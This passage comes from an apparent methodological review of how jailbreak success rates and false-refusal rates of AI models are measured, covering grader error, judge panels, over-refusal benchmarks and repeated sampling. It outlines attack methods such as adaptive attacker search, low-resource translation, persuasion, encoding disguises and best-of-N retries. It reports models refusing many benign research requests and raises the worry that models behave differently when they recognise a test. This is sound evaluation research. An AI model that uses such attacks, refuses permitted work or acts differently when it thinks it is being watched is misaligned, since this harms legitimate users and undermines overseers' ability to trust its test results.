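Even if two tests allow the same number of tries, their success rates can include answers to requests that aren't harmful. Chu and colleagues' set of 160 harmful requests includes one for tips on using adult dating apps. They also reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for requests about political activities, and presented this as a failure to enforce OpenAI's ban. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten requests in that category and judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly acceptable. Many of the reported successes may therefore have been proper answers to legitimate questions. The 83% from simple repetition has the same weakness, since it uses the same 160 requests.

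Grader error can make two equally safe systems look different. If α is the true success rate, the grader will report on average

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR (the true-positive rate) is the share of harmful answers that the grader recognises, and FPR (the false-positive rate) is here the share of harmless answers that it wrongly marks as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two systems that both have a true rate of 50%. On the first system's answers the grader has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16%, so it reports 46%. On the second system's answers it has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%, so it reports 60%. The grader is right about 80% of the answers in both cases. Publishing its overall accuracy would not reveal the problem.

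In practice, graders make more mistakes with some models than with others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two graders frequently mistook one safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful answer, but rarely made that mistake with other models. They also suggest that attacks which confuse the model with strings of nonsense may appear more successful than they are, because they produce garbled answers that graders misread.

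Subtracting one rate from another, as the Resilience Gap does, doesn't necessarily remove this error. Suppose 10% of a system's answers are unsafe with or without an attack, and the grader recognises 90% of them. If it wrongly flags 5% of the safe answers to plain requests and 12% of the safe answers to disguised ones, the measured unsafe rate is 13.5% for plain requests and 19.8% for disguised ones. The system would appear to have a gap of 6.3 points even though the attacks had no effect. Maple and colleagues found that their model graders tended to mark safe answers as unsafe, and are withholding each system's scores for individual kinds of harm until they can publish margins of error.

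A tester who knows the error rates can correct for them, by having people label a sample of answers from each system and solving the formula for α:

α = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the first imaginary system, this gives (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16), or 50%, and the result for the second system is the same. The correction needs separate labels for every system, and preferably for every attack, which costs far more than running one automated grader on everything.

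#### What remains usable

Few comparisons between separate papers will meet these two strict conditions. None can meet them perfectly, because nobody knows the true success rate, and even experts disagree about borderline answers.

Much of the evidence is still useful despite these problems. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt from their criticism red-teaming that aims to find vulnerabilities rather than measure how common they are. One harmful answer proves that the system can produce it, even if the reported percentages are wrong. Comparisons within one study are also much more reliable when every system faces the same goals, the same number of tries and a grader with known error rates.

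Success rates measured with different numbers of tries can still show which attack is stronger if the attack with fewer tries has the higher rate. Suppose attack A succeeds on 60% of goals with a single try, and attack B succeeds on 30% of the same goals with the best of 100. Giving A more tries could only raise its rate, and giving B fewer could only lower its rate. A is the stronger attack on that system at any equal number of tries up to 100, provided the grader isn't badly biased in A's favour. The comparison between Huang's attack and its rival fails because the attack with the higher rate also had more tries.

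### What a different grader does to the score

Nguyen and colleagues applied three graders to eight attacks on three small open models, using the same 50 requests. One grader counts any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success. Another is a trained classifier, and the third is a language model that applies StrongREJECT's criteria. One attack translates requests into languages with little training data. The phrase-matching grader counted it as successful in 96.0% of cases, the classifier in 62.7% and the language model in 2.7%. It ranked first of the eight attacks under the first two graders and last under the third. The researchers read 50 of the answers, and 31 had only translated the request back into English.

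The graders don't fall into a simple order from lenient to strict. The classifier gave the fictional-scenario attack a success rate of 0%, while the language model gave it 37.3%. Three small models and 50 requests are too few to estimate how large such differences are for commercial assistants, but they show that changing the grader can reverse a ranking.

*When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in Garak, an open-source scanner that security teams use. Garak sends a model hundreds of attack prompts and reports a success rate for each category of attack. Most of its built-in graders look for fixed words or patterns. Erez and colleagues regraded about 23,000 pairs of prompts and answers with a language model. Garak's graders and the language model disagreed on more than 5% of the answers in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six categories.

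Disagreement doesn't show which grader is wrong, so a third model graded the answers from the 22 unstable categories. The original graders agreed with it 72% of the time, and the language model agreed with it 89% of the time. For malware requests, the original grader agreed with the third model on only 20.7% of answers. However, the original graders did better than the language model in four categories, so replacing all of them would make some scores less accurate. The third model is also an imperfect reference. It agreed with a human reader, who was one of the researchers, on 93% of 200 answers.

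Erez and colleagues say that reported success rates can vary by up to 33 points in either direction depending on the grader. This is the worst case, in which all of a grader's errors in a category skew the success rate in the same direction. If a grader wrongly passes ten answers in a hundred and wrongly fails another ten, the success rate it reports is still correct, even though its accuracy is 80%.

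### How many apparent successes survived a panel

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested much stronger models with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. The models were Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and later Fable 5.1. An attacker model generated the jailbreaks, and a scoring model flagged answers that looked like successes. Five judge models, each from a different company, reviewed every flagged answer, and Franco counted an answer as a success only if at least four judges rated it harmful.

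Of the 6,840 answers that the scoring model flagged as successes, 3,217 (47%) were confirmed on review. A test that relied on the scoring model alone would have reported more than twice as many successes. For Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 combined, about 37% were confirmed. The share ranged from 15.5% in one set of attacks on Opus 4.8 to 93.8% in one set on Fable 5.1, so no single correction factor can convert an unreviewed success rate into a reviewed one.

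Four of the five judges rated between 58% and 67% of the flagged answers harmful, but the fifth, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, rated only 20% harmful. So in more than half of the confirmed cases, Gemini must have voted no and the other four yes. Franco kept every vote, so he can show what results other voting rules would have given. The table covers two kinds of attack that all three models faced: adaptive search, in which the attacker model revises its prompts after reading the replies, and persuasion, which rephrases the request once without feedback.

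| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 2 of 5 | 9.91% | 4.13% | 9.75% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 has the lowest attack success rate under every voting rule. Fable 5.1 looks slightly safer than Opus 4.8 if one or two votes are enough to count an attack as successful, but three times as vulnerable if the vote must be unanimous. Franco also used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1 than against the other two, so part of its higher rate could come from a better attacker. He considers the direction of the difference between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 defensible but its exact size uncertain.

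This kind of panel removes false alarms but can't find successful attacks that the scoring model missed, because the judges see only flagged answers. This matters for the 93.8% figure, which comes from a set of attacks on Fable 5.1 that the attacker model also scored. The panel may have upheld such a high share of its flags because the model was more accurate, or because it flagged only the most obvious cases and missed others.

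Several judges are not necessarily better than one. When Erez and colleagues let three language models vote, the majority agreed with their reference 88.1% of the time, compared with 89.3% for the best single model. Human readers have not checked Franco's panel on a large scale, but he read a random sample of the answers to persuasion attacks on Fable 5.1 that all five judges had rated harmful. About a fifth opened with a refusal or a warning and then supplied the harmful content. A grader that looks for refusal phrases would have marked those answers as safe, the opposite of its mistake with the translated requests.

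#### Refusing to answer, and the mix of goals

The three Claude models also differed in how often they replied. Opus 4.8 returned some text in 91.0% of the attempts behind the table, Fable 5.1 in 76.4% and Fable 5 in 56.1%. The adaptive search succeeded in 8.52% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 5.02% against Fable 5, but among attempts that got a reply, the rates were 10.13% and 9.74%. Most of the difference in that attack therefore came from Fable 5 replying less often. Under persuasion, Fable 5 kept its advantage even among attempts that got a reply, with a success rate of 0.69%, compared with 3.07% for Opus 4.8 and 9.50% for Fable 5.1.

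An empty reply is as good as a refusal when the goal is to estimate how much harmful content gets out. But a high share of empty replies may mean that the system also leaves legitimate requests unanswered, and Franco's set can't show whether it does because it contains no legitimate requests. An empty reply may also come from a classifier rather than the model, so a test over a public API doesn't necessarily measure the model alone.

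The choice of goals can also change how the models rank. On the requests behind the table, attacks succeeded less often overall against Opus 4.8 than against Fable 5.1. In cybersecurity, however, they succeeded 9.24% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 1.17% of the time against Fable 5.1. On requests about psychological manipulation, they succeeded 45.6% of the time against Fable 5.1. With more cybersecurity requests and fewer about manipulation, Fable 5.1 would have ranked as the safer of the two. Chouldechova and colleagues say testers must define the population of goals, which matters in practice because a bank and a school would want different mixes.

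The mix of attacks also affects the success rate. Franco made another 46,956 attempts on Opus 4.8 with fixed disguises, such as encoding the request, and only 80 succeeded. Pooling all his attempts on that model would have given a success rate of about 2%, compared with 5.76% in the table. The weak result for fixed disguises is one of the study's more reliable findings, because even if each of the 80 successes had reached a different goal, they would have covered about 1% of the 7,826 goals, while the adaptive search reached 8.52%.

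These rates don't describe an ordinary user's experience of the Claude apps, because Franco did not model the system prompts, output filters and monitoring that a finished product adds.

### Figures that developers publish at release

Developers test a model on fixed sets of requests before releasing it and publish the results in a system card. Anthropic's cards report the harmless response rate and an over-refusal rate, which is the share of benign requests that the model refuses. Some tests use a single prompt (single-turn) and others use a longer conversation (multi-turn).

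Anthropic describes the results of its standard safety tests on Fable 5.1's underlying model as mixed compared with the previous version. The classifiers still block some benign or borderline uses, though Anthropic reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Fable 5.1's successor on 9 November.

The cards for other Claude models show why both measures are needed. Anthropic tested cybersecurity requests in Claude Code, its programming tool, and found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more benign ones. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 had high harmless response rates on single-turn requests and some of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. Published scores can also depend on late changes to the product. Before releasing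 Fable 5, Anthropic found that the model had become worse at handling some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and largely dealt with this by changing the instructions that claude.ai gives it.

These results cannot be ranked against those of OpenAI or Google, because each company uses its own policy, prompts and grader. An answer that one company counts as harmless may violate another's rules. The mix of prompts also affects the score. An assistant that correctly handles 99.9% of easy harmful prompts and 91% of hard ones will score 99.0% on a set with one hard prompt in ten, but 95.5% on a set where half the prompts are hard. A reader who saw those two scores under different company names would probably conclude that one assistant was safer.

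The instructions that surround a model also affect how it answers, as the claude.ai fix showed for Fable 5, so a small difference between companies could come entirely from the test set-up. Comparing companies requires an outsider who sends all of them the same requests. FAR.AI did this with four leading models for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which scores each model by how much it would cost to break.

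### Scores near 100%, and models that recognise a test

Systems with harmless response rates above 99% are hard to tell apart. If one system fails on 0.5% of harmful prompts and another on 0.1%, the first is five times as likely to give a harmful answer, but it would be expected to give only four more such answers on a set of 1,000 prompts. A tester would need about 3,000 independent prompts for each system to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level.

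Grader error makes the task even harder. If the grader recognises 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones, the reported failure rates for these two systems will be about 0.95% and 0.59%. Most of the reported failures would be grader mistakes, and a fivefold difference between the systems would shrink to a ratio of about 1.6 to 1. In Erez and colleagues' study, the best single grader was wrong, judged against the study's reference, about 11% of the time on the categories where graders disagree. When scores are this close to 100%, people should read every reported failure before comparing the totals.

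Harder tests still show differences between systems. The two kinds of attack that Franco ran on all three models succeeded 0.42% to 8.75% of the time, depending on the model and the attack. Plain single-turn requests can still catch a release that has become worse, since a drop in block rate from 99.5% to 95% would be easy to see, but they are no longer much use for deciding which of two good systems is better.

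A high score may also depend on the model recognising that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as one of its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. That section is about models that might pursue their own goals, but the same concern applies to tests of harmful requests. A request for something dangerous, with no earlier conversation or apparent reason for asking, looks much more like a benchmark item than most real messages do.

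If a model refuses more often when it recognises a test, a fixed set will overstate its block rate in live use. The set could also understate that rate if the model treats a test as harmless and answers more freely. A classifier that scores only the text is less prone to this problem, because it gives the same text the same score whether a tester or a real user sent it.

To measure whether a model refuses more often when it recognises a test, a tester could send the same harmful goal once in the style of a benchmark and once in the middle of a realistic task, and compare the refusal rates. Realistic context can also make a request seem more legitimate, so the tester would need matching pairs of benign requests to see how much the context alone changes refusals. Training on published prompts can produce a similar pattern even if the model doesn't recognise the test, because it has learned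 to refuse those particular requests. New, unpublished requests in the same benchmark style would help to tell the two explanations apart. A model that had memorised the old prompts should refuse the new ones less often, while a model that recognises the style should refuse them just as often.

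## Tests with legitimate requests

To measure false refusals, a tester needs requests that the assistant ought to answer. Everyday questions are inefficient for this. If an assistant wrongly refuses one legitimate request in 2,000, a tester who sends it 1,000 everyday questions has about a 61% chance of seeing no refusals. Researchers therefore write harmless requests that a cautious system is likely to mistake for harmful ones.

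### How testers provoke false refusals

The first test devoted to legitimate requests was XSTest, for which Paul Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 harmless prompts by hand. *Health-ORSC-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes XSTest's prompts as relying on words with two meanings, figures of speech and safe contexts. A question about how to kill a frozen computer program would fit this description. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) similarly pairs an alarming word with a setting that makes it harmless, such as "shoot" in competitive games or "morphine" in academic chemistry.

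Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2025) automated the method in *OR-Bench*. They rewrote toxic prompts as safe ones that still look harmful, and filtered the results with several moderation models. *OR-Bench* has 80,000 such prompts, including a harder subset of 1,000, and was used to test 32 models. It also includes 600 toxic prompts, because a system that answers everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

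Researchers have since built tests for particular fields. Zhang and colleagues started with 2,306 harmful requests about health and used a language model to turn them into harmless ones. They kept the prompts that at least four of seven moderation models classified as harmless. That left 31,920 prompts, which they sorted by how many of 30 assistants refused them. Their hardest set, Hard-1K, contains only prompts that at least ten assistants refused.

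The way Hard-1K's prompts were selected guarantees a high average refusal rate. At least ten of 30 models refused each prompt, so the average across all 30 had to be at least 33%, and it was about 42%. GPT-5 refused 66.8% of the prompts and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B refused 81.1%, while Alibaba's Qwen-Max refused 0.1%. The set also favours models with unusual weaknesses, because it excludes prompts that only one or two models refuse.

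Fixed sets of legitimate requests, like sets of harmful ones, become less useful over time because developers can train on them. *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs* (2025) addresses this with OverBench, which generates prompts tailored to each model and updates them as models change. Its first version had 450,000 prompts for 25 models. But each model is tested on different prompts. If one model refuses 30% of its prompts and another refuses 20%, the figures don't show which would refuse more of the same requests.

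### RefusalBench: one task at three levels of risk

Prompts about different subjects also differ in difficulty, length and wording, so it can be hard to tell what caused a refusal. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) dealt with this in *RefusalBench* by changing only one thing at a time. In May 2026 they tested 19 models on 141 prompts about protein design, a common task in drug research.

The prompts form 47 bundles of three, in which the task stays the same and only the target protein changes. The benign version uses a human protein with no known biosecurity risk. The borderline version uses a protein from a dangerous organism, such as the tuberculosis bacterium. The dual-use version uses a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled pathogens. If a model answers the benign version but refuses the dual-use version, the target protein is probably the reason.

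Weidener and colleagues sent each prompt to each model five times, with the same short system prompt. Three judge models graded the replies. Fifteen separate control prompts asked openly for help making something more harmful, with no medical or defensive purpose, so every model should have refused them. Seven models refused all 75 attempts. Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused only once.

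Refusal rates on the 141 main prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. The table shows results for seven of the models. Youden's J here is the share of dual-use prompts refused minus the share of benign prompts refused.

| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | All 141 | Control set | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 100% | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 90.9% | 100% | 0.234 |
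| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 74.6% | 100% | 0.677 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 100% | 0.298 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 100% | 0.787 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 7.8% | 96.0% | 0.132 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 1.3% | 0.004 |

Kimi K2.6 has the highest refusal rate, about twice that of Grok 4.20, which ranks seventh. But Kimi refuses almost everything, including benign prompts. Compared with Grok, it refuses about 14 more of every 100 dual-use prompts and nearly 90 more of every 100 benign ones. When the 19 models are ranked by Youden's J, Grok comes first and Kimi thirteenth.

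The same comparison can show whether a stricter release is a better one. Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7 both refused every dual-use prompt, but Opus 4.5 refused 32.9% of the benign prompts and Opus 4.7 refused 76.6%. J, the dual-use refusal rate minus the benign refusal rate, therefore fell from 0.671 to 0.234. The four Claude models gave a safety policy as the reason for almost all their refusals. Weidener and colleagues interpret the results as describing Anthropic's whole service, including its filters, rather than the models alone.

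#### Which refusals J counts as correct

J counts every refusal of a dual-use prompt as correct, which is debatable. These prompts still have a legitimate research purpose. For example, somebody designing a protein that binds to a toxin may be working on an antidote. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes a policy of refusing requests that show clear intent to break the law, without over-refusing sensitive ones. By that standard, some of the refusals that put Grok at the top are arguably mistakes.

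The alternative is to calculate J from the control set, whose prompts no researcher has a good reason to send. Grok still comes first, at 0.970, and Kimi still scores below 0.1. But Gemini 3.1 Pro moves from eighth place to second, because it refuses blatant requests and answers most of the ambiguous ones. The live results table in Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench* uses this version of J, so its order differs from the paper's. It also lists a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, which refused 57% of the benign prompts and has a J of 0.43, though two of the three judges had changed by then.

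#### A second biology test disagrees

Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (*BioTIER*, 2026) sent 52 models 144 biology questions that they should answer and 398 that they should refuse for general users. Most models answered over 98% of the legitimate questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 had the lowest rates, at 76.3% and 78.7%. In both tests, then, Claude models refused an unusually large share of legitimate biology requests.

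The two studies' results for Kimi K2.6 conflict sharply. In Marshall and colleagues' test, it answered about 98% or more of the legitimate questions and refused fewer than 30% of the dangerous ones. GPT-5.5 also answered nearly all the legitimate questions, although it had refused 57.9% of the benign protein-design prompts. Differences between the requests could explain much of the gap for GPT-5.5, since the protein-design prompts ask for working methods and many of Marshall and colleagues' legitimate questions are short and conceptual. That seems less likely to explain Kimi's results, but the two teams may have accessed the model through different services, and they handled empty replies differently. Until somebody resolves the conflict, Kimi's 94.6% illustrates how a refusal rate can mislead, but it may not describe the model accurately.

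The system prompt can also change the result. When Weidener and colleagues told Amazon's Nova Pro to refuse whenever in doubt, its refusal rate on a subset of the prompts rose from under 1% to 86.7%. The refusal rates of the two Claude models in that experiment varied by less than seven percentage points across all the system prompts.

### Whether stricter systems refuse more legitimate requests

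Zhang and colleagues report that safety scores and false refusal rates had a rank correlation of 0.878 across the models in OR-Bench, so the models that blocked the most toxic prompts also tended to refuse the most harmless ones. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.099) between how often models carried out harmful instructions and how often they refused benign ones, among 72 models that received instructions for a robot caring for patients. On average, these models refused 11.9% of benign instructions.

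The choice of legitimate requests probably explains part of the difference. OR-Bench's prompts are meant to resemble harmful ones, so a model that becomes more cautious will refuse more of them. But a model can become stricter about clearly harmful instructions without refusing more requests that look nothing like them.

A model can also refuse more dangerous questions without refusing many more legitimate ones. When Marshall and colleagues retested Gemini 3.1 Pro in July, weeks after their first test, its refusal rate for dangerous questions had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%. The rate at which it answered legitimate questions changed by no more than about two percentage points. Google had evidently changed the safeguards between the two runs, because the API itself made none of the refusals in the first run and nearly all of them in July.

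### What counts as a refusal

All these rates depend on which replies the tester counts as refusals. Weidener and colleagues sort replies into five classes: full compliance, partial compliance (the model does the task but leaves out important parts), indirect refusal (it deflects or answers a narrower question), direct refusal, and replies with no usable content. Their refusal rate counts direct and indirect refusals.

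Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the dual-use prompts depends heavily on what counts as a refusal. It refused 6.4% of the prompts directly and 10.6% indirectly, and it partially answered 64.3%. Its refusal rate is therefore 6.4% counting only direct refusals, 17.0% including indirect ones, and 81.3% including partial answers as well.

Phrase matching is a cruder way to identify refusals. The detector in *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) checks only the opening of a reply, so it counts an apology followed by a useful answer as a refusal.

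#### Safe completions

This problem has grown because OpenAI now trains its models to give such mixed replies. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a method that judges the model's answer rather than the user's apparent intent. The model can answer fully, decline and suggest alternatives, or give a safe completion, which is general guidance without the details that would make it dangerous. During training, the reward is

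r = h × s

where h is how helpful the answer is and s is how well it follows the safety policy, each from 0 to 1. An unsafe answer earns nothing however helpful it is, and a safe but useless one earns little.

Yuan and colleagues tested safe completions on about 9,000 prompts on sensitive subjects from real ChatGPT use. They graded safe answers for helpfulness from 1 to 4, with a flat refusal scoring 1, safety advice 2, a partial answer 3 and a full answer 4. In a comparison of two models that differed only in their safety training, safe completions gained more than a full point on malicious prompts, partly because replacing a flat refusal with safety advice raises the score by a point even if the user still doesn't get what they asked for. The gains were small on benign and dual-use prompts, which are the relevant ones for legitimate users.

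On a separate set of 620 prompts related to biological risk, the model trained on safe completions matched the refusal-trained model on safety and scored about half a point higher on helpfulness. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, also compared the two models' answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's.

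Zhang and colleagues measured refusals on their hardest health prompts by matching keywords, and safe completions by having another model judge whether each reply contained at least a partial answer. Qwen-Max refused 0.1% of the prompts but gave at least a partial answer to only about 70%, so roughly 30% of its replies neither refused nor helped much. Meditron-7B, a small medical model, helped with fewer than 10%, although its 6.9% refusal rate alone would make it look like one of the better models for a doctor to use.

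The table's columns show how the same replies score under four methods: Zhang and colleagues' keyword matching, Weidener and colleagues' refusal rate, Marshall and colleagues' rule that a reply must contain the specific substance requested, and Yuan and colleagues' helpfulness scale.

| Reply to a legitimate request | Keywords | Direct or indirect refusal | Requested substance | Helpfulness (1–4) |
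|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | Refusal | Refusal | Refusal | 1 |
| Safety advice in place of an answer | Depends on wording | Refusal | Refusal | 2 |
| Apology, then a useful partial answer | Refusal | Answer | Answer | 3 |
| Full answer with a warning | Usually an answer | Answer | Answer | 4 |

*DUAL-Bench* (2025) notes a related problem with OR-Bench, which counts some safe completions as refusals because it includes indirect refusals in its count. OR-Bench calls refusal "a false binary".

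If an assistant can fall back to a weaker model instead of refusing, testers must also decide whether to count rerouting as a false refusal. Suppose an assistant receives 100 legitimate requests, refuses four and sends ten to a weaker model, which answers nine of them well. The false refusal rate is 14% if rerouting counts, as it should when the test measures how often safeguards interfere with legitimate work. That rate overstates the harm to users, because only 5% of the requests end without useful help. But a tester who reads only the final replies would miss most of the interference.

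None of these methods accounts for what the user needed the answer for. *IatroBench* (2026) objects that ordinary scoring treats refusing to tell a joke the same as refusing to help decide how urgently a patient needs care, so it weights omissions by medical urgency. The term "over-refusal" also doesn't always refer to a refusal. In *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), a test on cancer treatment recommendations, "clinical over-refusal" means failing to label a partially supported recommendation as such, which includes wrongly calling it fully supported.

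### Legitimate security requests

Testers find it harder to agree on which security requests are legitimate than on whether a human protein is harmless, because they can't verify a prompt's claim that the system's owner gave permission.

Developers also tend to report security skills and safeguards together. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* lists the HackerBench v0.2 test in its chapter on cyber capabilities and safeguards, next to CyberGym, CVE-Bench and SecureCodeReview. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* also includes HackerBench v0.2. The meaning of any security test score depends on whether it counts completed tasks or appropriate decisions about whether to help.

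A test that counts only completed tasks scores a refusal the same as a failed attempt. Suppose a model completes 60 of 100 authorised security tasks, refuses 25 and fails at 15. Its score is 60%, but it completed 80% of the tasks it attempted. Looser safeguards might make this model much more useful to a security team, but they would not help a model that attempted all 100 tasks and completed 60. Reporting refusals separately would distinguish the two models.

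### Whether provoked refusals matter to ordinary users

A high refusal rate on prompts designed to cause refusals is weak evidence of how often most people are refused. Some of the prompts are also strange. One of Zhang and colleagues' supposedly harmless examples, which fifteen models refused, is a request for a way to reinterpret the colours in magnified images of skin so that they support an "illusory melanocytic story". Few patients or doctors would write this, and a reader could reasonably take it as a request to fake medical evidence.

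Researchers can make the prompts more realistic. *SSP-Bench* (2026) instructs its prompt-writing model to keep questions short and conversational, and to leave out justifications such as "for my thesis", because real users tend to assume good faith. Yuan and colleagues used prompts that people had actually sent. But both sets consist of sensitive requests, so neither can give the false refusal rate for all users, which requires production traffic.

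The main reply to the objection is that an average over all users hides the people affected most. Suppose 100,000 people each send an assistant 20 legitimate requests a week. The assistant refuses 30% of the requests from the 500 people who work on pathogens or toxins, and 0.01% of everyone else's. The overall false refusal rate is only about 0.16%, but those 500 people, 0.5% of the users, receive 94% of the false refusals.

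Marshall and colleagues found that false refusals of biology requests by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 clustered in subjects close to the dangerous ones, such as virology and biosafety. They take this as a sign that the models are not broadly restrictive. However, these refusals could still affect much of a virologist's work.

False refusal rates also depend on the task. On Weidener and colleagues' benign prompts, which all concerned human proteins, the four Claude models refused 10.1% of requests to predict a protein's structure and 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme.

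Refusals are also more disruptive in automated research, where one refusal can stop a whole series of steps. If a project needs ten steps and the assistant has an independent 10% chance of refusing each one, the project has about a 35% chance of finishing.

These results make it plausible that false refusals are concentrated in certain professions, but the tests don't measure this because they sort requests by subject and task rather than by the user's job. A virologist may mostly ask the assistant to edit grant applications, and a student may send the question about toxins. To measure the effect on a profession, researchers would need a sample of its members' real requests and people from the field to judge which refusals were mistaken. A developer could then publish false refusal rates for virologists, security testers and doctors alongside the average for all users.

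## Tests that repeat and reword the same request

Anyone who gets a refusal, whether a virologist or an attacker, can repeat the request or reword it. Most of the tests described so far send each request once, in one wording, so they don't measure the effect of retrying. A language model picks its words partly at random, so identical requests can get different decisions. The decision can also change with the request's wording, language and position in the conversation, and with the system prompt.

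### Two systems with the same average

Suppose a tester sends 100 harmful prompts to two systems. In system A, each prompt gets through 5% of the time. In system B, five prompts always get through and the other 95 never do. Both have an average attack success rate of 5%. If the tester sends every prompt 20 times and the tries are independent, about 64% of the prompts will get through system A at least once, but only 5% will get through system B.

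Running the test twice would usually distinguish the two systems. The same five prompts get through system B again, so its developer can study them and fix the problem. About five prompts also get through system A on the second run, but they are mostly different from those in the first run, so its developer has no particular prompt to fix.

The average doesn't show how success rates vary across prompts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models this variation with a Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, α and β, with a mean of α / (α + β). If the mean is 5%, the distribution matches system A when both parameters are very large and system B when both are close to zero. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.95, which is between these extremes, about 17% of prompts would get through at least once in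 20 tries.

Real models also fall between the two extremes. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) sent 5,694 prompts to the open model Qwen 2.5 7B, five times each in one run and 150 times each in another. The share of unsafe answers was almost the same in both runs (7.50% and 7.54%), but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer doubled from 771 to 1,554. The other 73% of prompts never got an unsafe answer in 150 tries, though practically all of them would have if every prompt had the same 7.5% chance on each try.

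Testers can find hidden failures with fewer repeats by focusing on the prompts most likely to fail. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a program on the first five answers to each prompt, then used it to rank the prompts that had not yet failed by how likely they seemed to fail later. The top 10% accounted for about 25% of the failures that the longer run revealed.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, collected 10,000 answers to each of 313 plain harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when they always chose the most likely next word. With 10,000 random samples per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%. Grader error may inflate these last two figures, because a request counts even if only one of its 10,000 answers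 is wrongly marked harmful.

Since so many samples are expensive, Angell and colleagues also developed a shortcut. They change the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, and collect k answers from that version. They then estimate the original model's chance of a harmful answer as

(1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

where h(xᵢ) is 1 if answer xᵢ is harmful and 0 if not, and p(xᵢ) and q(xᵢ) are the probabilities of that answer under the original and the unsafe model. A harmful answer that the unsafe model is 1,000 times as likely to produce therefore counts as a thousandth of a success. With this method, 500 answers are enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. But it requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers of commercial assistants rarely have.

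### Flip rate, agreement and the worst of several tries

The flip rate is the share of prompts that get different decisions when a tester repeats them. It rises with the number of tries, so it means little unless that number is given. A prompt that gets through 5% of the time has about a 10% chance of flipping in two tries and a 64% chance in 20.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) defines a stability index as the share of a model's answers to one prompt that fall in the most common category. If a model refuses a prompt 16 times out of 20, the index is 0.8.

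Paraphrase agreement is the share of requests that get the same decision in every wording. A tester can also measure the share of pairs of wordings that get the same decision. If a system refuses four of five wordings of a request, six of the ten possible pairs agree, so the request scores 60% by pairs and zero under the stricter rule that every wording must match.

The worst-of-k result counts a request as a failure if any of its k variants fails. This reflects the position of an attacker, who needs only one variant to get through. The variants' separate failure rates are not enough to calculate it, because it also depends on how often they fail on the same requests. If two variants each fail on 10% of requests, the worst-of-two failure rate can be anywhere from 10%, if they fail on the same requests, to 20%, if they fail on entirely different ones.

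### Repeating the same words

Larsen sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models with between 7 and 12 billion parameters. Each model received each prompt 20 times, at four temperatures with five random seeds each (a seed is a number that fixes the model's random choices). The flip rate ranged from 18% to 28% across the models. Part of that rate comes from changing the temperature. When only the seed changed, the average flip rate was 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.

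These figures count a change from a refusal to a partial answer as a flip. The average over all 20 tries was 24.9%, but it fell to 11.4% when Larsen counted partial answers as refusals. Flips were concentrated in certain subjects. The stability index was below 0.8 for 89% of prompts about copyright, 22% of those about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm.

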